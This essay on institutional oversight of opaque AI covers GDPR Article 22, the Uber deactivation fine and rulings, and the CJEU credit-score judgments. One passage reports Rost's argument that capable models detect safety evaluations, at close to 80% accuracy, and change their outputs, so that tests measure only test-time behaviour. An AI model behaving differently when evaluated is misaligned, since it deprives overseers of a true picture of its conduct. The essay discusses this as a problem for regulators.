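# How institutions can challenge, correct, override, monitor and prohibit AI systems they cannot fully inspect

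## Opaque AI systems and the points where an institution can step in

An AI system is opaque when the people who must answer for it cannot fully inspect or understand how it gets from an input to an output. Such systems already help decide who gets a loan, which defendants are released on bail and whose tax return is inspected. The courts, regulators, public agencies and firms responsible for these decisions often cannot inspect the systems behind them, but they can still intervene. An intervention point is a stage in a system's life when a named body has the power, information and time to change what happens. Most systems pass through several between purchase and shutdown.

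A system's developer (EU law says "provider") is the organisation that builds it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it on people or in public. These are often different organisations, so a deployer may have to defend in court a model that only the developer can inspect.

### Where the opacity comes from

Discussions of opaque AI usually start with three sources of opacity that the researcher Jenna Burrell identified in 2016. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) recounts them as deliberate secrecy by a company or state, the gap between people who can read code and people who cannot, and the complexity of machine learning at scale. One system can be opaque in all three ways at once. A claimant may lack the training to follow a statistical model, the agency that refused her claim may have signed a contract that keeps the model secret, and the vendor's own engineers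 may be unable to explain her score.

In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, Cofone proposes a different remedy for each cause of opacity. He proposes expert interpretation where people lack training, and close scrutiny of a company's reason where it chooses to withhold information. Where the system really is too complex to explain fully, he recommends partial disclosure, since engineers who cannot explain an individual output can still describe the data that went in, the error rates and the tests they ran.

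*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the systems that governments use into five classes, which differ in complexity. In a hand-coded system, programmers write the rules. A glass-box system learns its rules from data, but experts can still read them, as with a short decision tree. In a black-box system, even experts cannot read the learned rules. General-purpose systems, such as large language models, are black boxes that an outside company has trained for no particular task, so the deployer cannot see the training either. Agentic systems also take actions in pursuit of a goal. The boundaries between these classes are not sharp, because thousands of intersecting hand-written rules, or a linear regression with thousands of variables, can be more than a person can hold in mind.

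### Why a published model may not explain one decision

Even if the vendor publishes everything, the source code is less useful than it sounds. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that the code of a machine-learning system exposes only the method of learning, while the rule that decides cases comes from the data. That rule is in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that even full access to the weights may not reveal what caused a specific output.

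Developers often explain an opaque model with a second, simpler model that approximates it. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the person affected cannot tell whether hers is one of them. The explanation can also match the output but give the wrong reason for it. A model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record may never use race, yet because race correlates with both, an explanation model could reproduce its predictions with a rule about race. Tran adds that different explanation methods can attribute the same output to different features.

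Two further gaps arise outside the mathematics. Kroll and colleagues note that a person who has read the published rule can still wonder whether anyone applied it to her. The model may also be working as designed on a false record, in which case someone who can see the record can correct the decision without inspecting the model.

### Five powers

Institutions can take five kinds of action at an intervention point. A challenge is a demand by an affected person, or someone acting for them, to reconsider a decision. A correction changes a record, one decision, a group of past decisions or the system itself after someone finds an error. In an override, a person or a preset rule replaces the system's output or stops the system while it is running. Monitoring means continuing to collect evidence about how the system behaves in use. A prohibition is a rule or order that bans the system or one use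 of it.

The points where an institution can step in depend on one another. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which acts before or during use to prevent a failure, from oversight, which mostly detects failures and repairs them afterwards. They observe that oversight can prevent a failure only when some control is available to back it up. An alarm therefore prevents harm only if someone has the power to act on it.

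### One claim in an invented benefits office

In a hypothetical case, a city office that pays housing support buys a model that scores every claim and flags high-scoring claims for refusal. One claimant's former partner moved out last year, but the population register still lists him at her address. Her claim therefore goes in with two incomes, and the model flags it.

The office had its best chance to act when it bought the system, long before she applied. Cofone suggests asking a vendor what the system optimises for and whether that is what the buyer cares about. That question would have helped here, because the vendor trained the model on past refusals. Its score therefore predicts which claims clerks used to turn down rather than which claimants are ineligible. The office could also have written into the contract a right to see logs and error rates and to switch the model off. If a vendor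 says it cannot answer, Cofone suggests asking what that particular disclosure would compromise, since calling a system proprietary does not answer a question about error rates.

The office can next test the model by running it on old claims whose correct outcome it knows and comparing the results across groups of claimants. This requires only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs. White-box access, which lets an auditor inspect the weights and code, would show more, but harm often shows up in outcomes first. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that declines anyone out of work for over six months. The rule is perfectly easy to understand, but it may exclude women on maternity leave.

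The live data a system receives also contain mistakes. Rudin writes that COMPAS, a proprietary tool US courts use to predict re-arrest, takes more than 130 factors as input. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. In the housing office, the out-of-date register entry causes the harm, and the keeper of the register could correct it in minutes if anybody told them.

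After the system produces a score, a preset rule can still block the resulting flag, for instance if it rests on a register entry more than six months old. Otherwise the flag goes to a clerk. She has a landlord's letter saying that the claimant lives alone, but she cannot tell whether the score already accounts for the letter or how much the letter should lower the score. Rudin identifies this as a general problem with black boxes. For example, COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge may not know that. The clerk is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite contrary evidence. If she clicks "confirm" without weighing anything, the refusal is in substance a solely automated decision, because it seriously affects a person and involves no meaningful human judgment.

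The claimant needs a refusal letter that lists the household members the office counted, so that she can spot the error. A letter that mentions only "eligibility criteria" gives her nothing to dispute. If she appeals, a tribunal can restore her payment, and the office can start to learn from the reversal rate, the share of challenged decisions that reviewers change. But a successful appeal corrects only her own case, and everyone else with an outdated register entry stays refused until somebody looks for them.

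Later the vendor ships a new version, and the old test results no longer apply to the model in use. To handle this, Rost singles out a US Food and Drug Administration arrangement in which the maker of a medical device specifies in advance which changes it may make and which would trigger a new review. Finally, the office, a court or a regulator may decide to end the system's use, which is practical only if clerks can still process claims by hand.

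| Stage | Who can act there | What evidence they need |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The office's buyers and lawyers | What the model predicts, the origin of its training data, error rates by group |
| Testing | The office, an outside auditor | Old claims with known correct outcomes, and the model's outputs on them |
| Input data | The register's keeper, the claimant | The record as the model received it, with dates and sources |
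| Output | The office's technical staff, through preset limits | Live scores, the number of flags per day, the age of the data |
| Staff decision | The clerk | The case file, what the score covers and leaves out |
| Notice | The office, which writes the letter; the claimant, who reads it | The facts and reasons behind the refusal, the deadline for appeal |
| Appeal | A reviewer or tribunal | The full file, the rule that applied, new proof from the claimant |
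| Update | The vendor, and the office if its contract allows | A list of changes, fresh tests, reversals since the last version |
| Withdrawal | The office's leadership, a court, a regulator | The pattern of harm, the legal ground for stopping, a working substitute |

Most of the right-hand column consists of records that the office or the vendor would hold anyway, and hardly any of it requires reading the model's weights. The hard part is getting those records to the person who can use them.

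### What makes an intervention point real

An organisation chart can show all nine stages and still give nobody any grip on the system. Four things have to be present.

To override a system, staff first need the authority to depart from its output. A clerk whose manager penalises departures from the score has no real power to override it, even if the software has a button for doing so. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person's job is to approve a decision the machine has already made, which reduces human review to a formality.

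The person also needs the right information. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the basic requirement of oversight. An auditor who cannot tell a wrong refusal from a right one will see no errors in the housing office's logs, even when there are some.

Some systems act too fast for anyone to step in, so engineers have to set the limits beforehand, as they do for the pumps that inject fuel into an engine. Appeals, by contrast, can be too slow. A tribunal may have the power and the facts to rule in a claimant's favour, but the ruling is of little use to her if it comes eight months later, after her landlord has evicted her.

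The last condition, and the one institutions most easily forget, is that appeals must affect the system. If successful appeals never reach the people who maintain the model or the register, the office will keep making the same error and correcting it on appeal. A remedy for one person is worth having, but it should not count as evidence that the system has improved.

### Does anyone have to look inside?

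Researchers disagree about how much of this can work while the model stays closed. Rudin argues that models used for high-stakes decisions should not be closed at all, and she rejects the premise that accuracy requires it. She reports that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to read the results let the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions by much more. She also reports that a model of three rules, using only age and number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. She thinks the secret product survives partly because nobody has a business plan for selling such a simple model.

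That case is strong for the housing office, whose data are incomes, dates and household sizes, but weaker for systems that process images or free text. Rudin thinks designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, and says she has yet to encounter a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box. Rystrøm and colleagues see a trade-off, because a model restricted to a simple form may reach acceptable accuracy by fitting the majority and neglecting minorities and unusual cases. Neither side's examples settle the question for every domain, which is a reason to require buyers to show that they tried a simple model and what they would lose by using it.

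Kroll and colleagues worry instead that disclosure achieves less than people expect. In their view, publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Too much openness can expose private data or help tax cheats avoid an audit, and a person who studies only her own case cannot tell whether the system treats groups differently. They want proof of procedural regularity, meaning that the office applied one announced set of rules consistently in each case. Cryptography offers ways to provide this proof. For example, an agency can publish a sealed digital fingerprint of its rule before using it, and a court can later check that the rule on file is the one the agency committed to, without the public ever seeing the rule. But the agency has to design for this from the start. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, went further, arguing that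 algorithms are fundamentally understandable.

An office can apply a bad rule consistently and still be unjust, as Kroll and colleagues concede. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that bias often has causes in wider social processes, which no technical guarantee about the code can address. In the housing office, a cryptographic proof would confirm only that the claimant got the same treatment as everyone else with a false register entry.

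Both positions assume that a system behaves the same whether or not someone is examining it. Rost argues that this assumption is failing. It holds for a sentencing tool, so forcing the tool's owner to disclose it restores oversight. But the most capable recent models can tell when they are undergoing a safety evaluation, with an accuracy that Rost puts at close to 80%, and they adjust their outputs. The test then measures only how the model behaves when tested. Handing over the weights and training logs does not solve this, because the evaluator may still be unable to work out what the model will do elsewhere. Rost finds disclosure equally weak where a company writes its own safety standard, runs the tests and interprets the results, since no outsider is in place to use what it discloses.

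The evidence for the wider pattern is thin. Rost rated six governance arrangements without a second rater, admits that the sample cannot separate the effects of highly capable systems from those of weak institutions, and offers the findings as hypotheses. The specific point about evaluations is harder to dismiss, and it weakens the popular comparison with the regulation of medicines. Tran makes this comparison, noting that authorities relied on trials, phased approvals and surveillance after sale without fully knowing why a drug works. If a model may behave differently because it is being tested, which a drug does not, regulators have to rely more on surveillance after release.

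Rost's most useful observation for institutions is that a regulator can order an AI system shut down without understanding its architecture. How much people need to know about a system therefore depends on which power they want to use. Stopping a system requires legal authority and some evidence of harm, but a person contesting a refusal needs reasons they can understand, and no one else's authority can substitute for those reasons.

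### The GDPR and the EU AI Act

Two European laws turn many of these powers into legal rights and duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and covers personal data, whatever technology is used to handle it. It lets people see the data an organisation holds about them and have errors corrected. It also restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and generally entitles people to human review of the ones it permits. Each member state has a data protection authority that can investigate an organisation, fine it or order it to stop using the data. How full an explanation the GDPR guarantees has been in dispute for years, and Rystrøm and colleagues note that the explanations available for a black-box system are only local approximations.

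The AI Act regulates the systems themselves according to risk. It bans some practices, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses and requires transparency in others. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules were due to apply in stages until August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then changed the timetable, citing delays in technical standards and national supervisory structures. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. High-risk systems built into products already covered by EU safety law have until 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. The existing bans and the duties for general-purpose models stayed in place, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act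 Amendments Enter Into Force* adds that most transparency duties still applied from 2 August 2026.

The amendment also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A developer can breach these bans without intending such output if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. An authority can establish this largely from the system's output and the safeguards around it. The invented housing office's model belongs to the stand-alone high-risk group because it decides on public benefits. If the office were in the EU, its AI Act duties for that model would begin in December 2027 at the earliest, and a claimant it refused before then would have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national administrative law.

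## Uber's automatic driver deactivations and the right to challenge a decision

Between 2018 and 2022, software at the ride-hailing company Uber could lock drivers out of the app for suspected fraud or low passenger ratings. Locked-out drivers could not take rides or earn money from Uber. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined the company €824,990,000. The AP found that no human had taken part in these decisions and that Uber had told drivers too little about them. Only one GDPR fine has been larger, the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. Uber appealed, and no court had yet given a final decision, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, dated 8 October 2026.

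### From a French complaint to a Dutch fine

The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint concerned the information Uber gave drivers, its transfers of their data outside the EU, and the automatic lockouts. The Ligue added to the complaint in 2021.

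Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" procedure, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads the case. Uber's is in Amsterdam, so the AP investigated, while the CNIL helped analyse the evidence and examined the draft decision. The single complaint led to three fines: €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers, and the €825 million in a decision dated 17 August 2026.

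That last decision covers two practices. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reported for Reuters that Uber temporarily suspended drivers whom its systems flagged as taking needless detours to inflate the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. According to the AP, Uber also locked drivers out temporarily for low passenger ratings and permanently for persistently low ones.

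### How Article 22 works

The GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions is in Article 22. To apply it, a regulator or court works through several steps.

The first question is whether a human took a meaningful part in the decision. Zwenne (2022), in lecture slides from Leiden, quotes an example from the joint guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities, in which software produces what is in effect a recommendation. If a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before deciding, the decision is no longer solely automated. But the review must be more than a gesture. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on Dutch rulings about Uber, cites the same guidelines to add that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

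The effect on the person must also be serious enough. Choosing which advertisement someone sees usually does not meet this threshold, but cutting off access to paid work meets it fairly easily.

A solely automated decision with such an effect is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the company relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

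The right to human intervention in Article 22 is a condition attached to decisions that an exception already permits. A company whose decision fits no exception cannot make it lawful by offering an appeal afterwards. People often describe Article 22 as a right to appeal to a human, which leaves out this requirement.

Separate articles require the company to tell people that it makes such decisions, and to give them meaningful information about the logic behind them and their likely consequences. In a case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice has since ruled on what an explanation must contain.

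### What the AP did not need to know

None of these steps requires anyone to understand how Uber's fraud software weighed a detour against a cancelled trip. The CNIL attributes the finding to a complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making. An investigator can check this using work procedures and account logs, which can show whether a member of staff assessed the case between the flag and the lockout. The finding about information depends on what Uber told drivers in its notices. The AP could have reached both findings even if Uber had kept its model entirely secret or been unable to explain it.

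The drawback of this approach is that the decision does not settle how good the model is. The GDPR forbids neither scoring drivers nor deactivating them, as the trade publication PPC Land points out. A fraud detector that was right 99 times in 100 would still have breached Article 22 if it locked drivers out by itself, while a much worse one might have been lawful with a genuine human check. So the fine does not clear any of the 171 drivers of fraud or show Uber how to make fewer false accusations. The law relies on human reviewers to catch errors, and the evidence from Allegheny County's child welfare score bears on how often they do.

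### When a human is present but only for show

The AP's case was relatively simple because it found no human involvement in the decisions. A company can make a case harder by putting an employee between the software and the decision. The Amsterdam courts had already dealt with that situation in lawsuits that other drivers brought over permanent deactivations for fraud.

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights* describes four drivers in the main case, three based in Britain and one in Portugal. Uber told them it had closed their accounts for fraud. It argued that software only raised the initial signal, that a specialised team then investigated under internal protocols, and that two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that in 2021 the court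 accepted this process as meaningful human intervention.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers, concluding that the involvement of Uber's employees was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account, explains that Uber had not shown how the employees influenced the outcome. The court also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or given them a chance to respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked from Krakow, and that Uber could not give examples or numbers of cases in which the team had based its final decision on a conversation with a suspended driver. According to TaxiPoint, a taxi trade publication, Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear either.

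The District Court accepted Uber's description of the procedure as sufficient, while the Court of Appeal heard much the same description and wanted evidence that the procedure had affected decisions. The Court of Appeal's approach is better, because any company can write a protocol that requires two signatures. Uber could have answered with fairly ordinary records, such as how many fraud flags the Krakow team had rejected, how long its members spent on a file and what they consulted besides the software's output. Those records would not have exposed the fraud model.

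The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court thought this made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. An interview is useful evidence, since a reviewer who hears the driver's side has at least one fact that the software lacked. But it is not strong evidence, because an employee can conduct an interview after making up their mind, and a company could respond to the ruling by only adding a scripted phone call to every deactivation.

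Uber also argued that it could withhold information about its fraud checks as a trade secret. It said drivers might use the details to evade the checks, and competitors might copy them. The court did not dismiss the interest in secrecy, but it found that refusing to disclose anything was neither proportionate nor necessary. Uber could protect its secrets by disclosing only part of the information.

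In two companion rulings on the same day, one against Uber and one against the ride-hailing company Ola, the court largely granted drivers' requests for information about other automated decisions, including ride allocation, price calculation and "fraud probability" scores. Metikoš nevertheless calls the three rulings only a partial victory, because the court held that the right to information about a decision's logic applies only when the decision is solely automated. If a company shows that a human took a real part in the decision, the driver also loses the right to an explanation, even if the software supplied nearly all the reasons. Metikoš prefers the broader reading that the Austrian data protection authority adopted in 2020, which covers decisions that software heavily shapes but a person formally makes. That reading seems right for someone trying to contest a decision, because a driver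 falsely accused of fraud needs the reasons whether or not a person approved the decision.

The drivers did not immediately get their information after winning in court. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had failed to comply with the appeal ruling in the cases of two drivers. ADCU, the drivers' union that backed the lawsuit, reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the penalties would grow by €4,000 for each additional day of non-compliance.

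### Uber's reply

Uber rejects the AP's decision and calls the fine disproportionate. It told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions*, 2026) that the AP had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and pointed to its current human reviews, other safeguards and drivers' opportunity to appeal. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber says it ended the temporary fraud suspensions in 2021 and the deactivations for low ratings in 2022. The European Data Protection Board also states in its summary that the violations have stopped. Their end is relevant to how much a penalty needs to change, but it is not a defence to a breach in 2019.

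Uber told Reuters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. Their length could matter in court because Article 22 requires a significant effect, and an hour's suspension affects a driver less than three weeks without income. But some suspensions may have been long, so nobody can judge this argument until Uber shows how long they lasted, including the worst cases.

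The AP found that computers had sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings, but Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports Uber's position as being that it *no longer* deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. Both reports paraphrase Uber, so the difference in wording may mean nothing. If the court hearing the appeal has to settle whether computers made these decisions, it can use records of who closed each account and when.

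Uber also said that few drivers were affected, and that it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and leaves out everyone Uber suspended for suspected fraud, so dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, overstates the amount per affected driver. According to PPC Land, the AP has not published its own count of affected drivers, so the total remains unknown.

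The fine is large mainly because Uber's turnover is large. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and PPC Land reports Uber's 2025 turnover as about €44.5 billion. The ceiling was therefore around €1.78 billion, and the AP imposed a little under half of that. The GDPR also requires authorities to consider the number of people affected when setting a fine, so Uber's argument about scale is probably a better ground for reducing the amount than for overturning the finding.

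### Six years from complaint to fine

If Uber's dates are right, the last of its unlawful practices ended about four years before the AP fined it. A driver locked out in 2019 had to wait seven years for a regulator to rule that the software should not have made that decision alone, and the ruling came too late to help the driver pay rent the month it happened.

Part of the delay arose because the complaint covered three subjects and crossed a border. Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million* dates the start of the Dutch investigation into the data transfers to April 2021, after the CNIL had forwarded the complaint. The AP then completed the cases on information and transfers before the one on automated decisions. This order was unfortunate because, of the three problems, only the lockouts stopped people from earning.

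Courts can act faster. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes an order from early 2021 that gave Uber one week to restore several drivers' accounts. Uber had failed to defend the case, so the court never weighed the company's arguments, and the order is a poor guide to what a contested lawsuit would achieve. But it does show that a judge can order reinstatement, which is the remedy a locked-out driver most wants.

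The drivers receive none of the fine. The founder of PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers seek their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action for compensation. A different foundation, Stichting WIE International, has already sued Uber over practices that it says continue today. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from its summons, the foundation claims that Uber's automated systems for setting drivers' pay and allocating rides also breach Article 22. It cites a preliminary estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48% of the Dutch drivers in its dataset ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the claim succeeds, Article 22 would apply to decisions that a platform makes far too often for a person to review each one.

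The complaint may have led Uber to change its practices well before the fine. Uber dropped the two practices in 2021 and 2022, while the French complaint and the drivers' lawsuits were under way, and a company facing both has good reason to change its procedures. But Uber has not said that this was why, and it may have had commercial reasons. It is also uncertain whether the fine deters other companies. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were still contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far. Uber is also contesting its 2023 and 2024 fines.

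### What newer laws require of a reviewer

The AP has been trying to define what counts as real human review, so that companies do not have to work it out from lawsuits. In March 2025 it opened a consultation on draft guidance under which human reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use that authority when warranted. PPC Land reports that, in an AP survey published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had the right to ask for a human reviewer.

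California's rules on automated decisions set a similar standard for human reviewers. According to The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), the rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer understands and evaluates the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Companies already using covered systems for significant decisions about employment, housing, education, finance or healthcare must comply by 1 January 2027. Uber's description of its Krakow team might have met this standard, since Uber said the team's members looked at other facts and could rule out fraud. A Californian regulator would then have to ask for proof, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did.

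The Californian rules also exempt companies that offer an appeal to a qualified human from some duties to let consumers opt out. Such an appeal helps a driver much less than a check before the lockout, unless the company answers it within days.

Colorado's SB 26-189, signed in May 2026, covers technology that *materially influences* a consequential decision, so a company cannot escape the law by having a token reviewer approve the output. From 1 January 2027, a company that makes an adverse decision about someone must send them a plain-language description of the technology's role within 30 days. The person can request certain personal data, corrections to it, and meaningful human review and reconsideration. The developer must also tell the company using its system what human review is appropriate. This is sensible because the developer usually knows more about where the system fails.

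Colorado weakens this protection by requiring the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A platform that locks out thousands of drivers could argue that reviewing each case properly would cost too much, even though a faulty model does the most damage when it affects that many people.

For now, Colorado's attorney general cannot enforce the law. The federal government joined a lawsuit against the state's earlier AI act, and on 27 April 2026 the court entered an agreed order that also covers this law, which replaced it. The order bars the attorney general from investigating or prosecuting violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on the plaintiff's request for an injunction. The plaintiff can file that request up to 28 days after Colorado adopts its final regulations, and the state had scheduled a public hearing on the regulations for 26 October 2026. The statute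 remains valid, so companies may have duties under it for some time before the state can enforce them.

In Britain, human review of a significant automated decision can now usually come after the decision instead of before it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the UK's version of Article 22 and keeps the old restrictions mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. Companies can make most other significant decisions by software alone if they inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. Under these rules, Uber could probably defend an automatic fraud suspension if it told the driver promptly and had a competent employee ready to review it.

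The EU may move in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. PPC Land reports that the proposed text would allow a company to let software alone make a decision even where a human could have made it.

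## Credit scores at the EU Court of Justice: what a challenger must be told

Uber both ran the software and locked drivers out, so a driver who wanted reasons at least knew whom to ask. With credit, a scoring agency usually calculates the score and a bank or phone company acts on it. When a lender refuses an applicant, the agency can say that it did not make the decision, and the lender can say that it does not know how the agency calculated the score. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) deal with this problem. The CJEU interprets EU law when a national court asks it to, and the national court then decides the case.

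### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells credit scores. A score estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. SCHUFA assigns the person to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as they did.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it refused to reveal the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

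OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether, when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule that Uber broke.

The CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit score was itself an automated decision. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that the scoring was automated. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score significantly affected the applicant, even though the bank issued the refusal.

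The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision. SCHUFA would then owe OQ no explanation, because it would not have made the decision. The bank might owe her an explanation but could not give it, because lenders generally don't have the information.

An authority can apply this test without seeing SCHUFA's formula. It needs the lender's records, particularly how many applicants with low scores got a loan anyway. If hardly any did, the score was decisive. The CJEU set no percentage, so it is unclear what happens when a bank overrules the score in, say, one case in five. This is awkward for an agency because its legal duties now depend on how its customers use the score.

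The judgment partly closes the gap that Metikoš criticised in the Amsterdam rulings, under which there was no right to an explanation if a human was really involved in the decision. Article 22 still covers a credit score when a bank clerk signs off nearly every low-score refusal. But the case involved a separate scoring agency, a lender and an applicant, and the CJEU did not say whether the same holds when a company's staff follow the company's own score.

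Agencies can still produce credit scores, but they need one of the exceptions in Article 22. SCHUFA's best candidate was a German provision on scoring. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this provision qualified as an exception, because it regulates the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but noted that SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis if the provision conflicted with EU law.

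### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused CK a €10-a-month contract. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had concluded, using an automated assessment, that she could not afford it. CK complained, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from having to disclose more.

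In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had breached the GDPR. The agency had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but this was not enough for her to understand the result. The ruling was final. However, the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had already met its obligation, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling.

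CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court noticed that the information the agency had sent her showed very good credit standing, although the refusal was based on an assessment that she was not creditworthy. Either the agency had described a different score from the one it gave the phone operator, or its description was wrong.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what information CK should receive. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check this information.

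### Why a formula does not count as an explanation

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The CJEU compared the language versions, which call for useful information in Dutch, relevant information in Romanian and significant information in Spanish, and treated these meanings as complementary. Because the right is meant to let a person give her view of the decision and contest it, the court concluded that she has "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data.

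A company cannot comply just by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. A company cannot avoid the duty to explain by saying that its system is too complicated.

The CJEU was right that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation on its own. A page of coefficients would not have told CK whether her age or her address led to her rejection, and a company could send one to look cooperative while revealing nothing. But the judges objected only to complex formulas. If a model is as simple as Rudin recommends, its scoring rule might fit on an index card and be the best explanation available.

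The word "actually" matters a great deal in CK's case. If the Vienna court confirms the mismatch, the agency must give her the profile it made for the phone operator and explain why that profile's result differs from the one based on "equal weighting". A clear explanation of the wrong score would be worse than no explanation, because it would lead her to prepare the wrong argument.

The CJEU gave CK less help with verification. The Vienna court had asked whether the explanation must let her check that it is true. The CJEU answered that a different part of the same article lets her check her personal data, but it did not adopt the expert's proposal to give her a list of scores for comparison. She can therefore find mistakes in the data used in the calculation, but she usually has to rely on someone else to find out whether the agency has described the calculation honestly.

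### One refusal with three true explanations

For scoring of this kind, the CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find a simpler, counterfactual explanation sufficient. In such an explanation, the company tells the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The CJEU did not make giving one a general duty.

Counterfactuals suit opaque systems because a company can produce one with only black-box access, by changing an input and running the model again.

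Suppose an agency scores applicants for phone contracts, and the phone company accepts anyone with at least 55 points. Everyone starts with 60. The agency adds 3 points for each year at the current address, up to 9 points, and subtracts 8 for a registered unpaid bill. It also subtracts up to 6 points for living in a district where past customers often failed to pay. One applicant scores 49, so the company refuses the contract.

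| Item | Her record | Points | A change that would have got her accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | Same for everyone | 60 | None |
| Time at address | One year | +3 | Three years, for a total of 55 |
| Unpaid bills | One | −8 | No unpaid bill, for a total of 57 |
| Postcode | A district with the full deduction | −6 | A district with no deduction, for a total of 55 |

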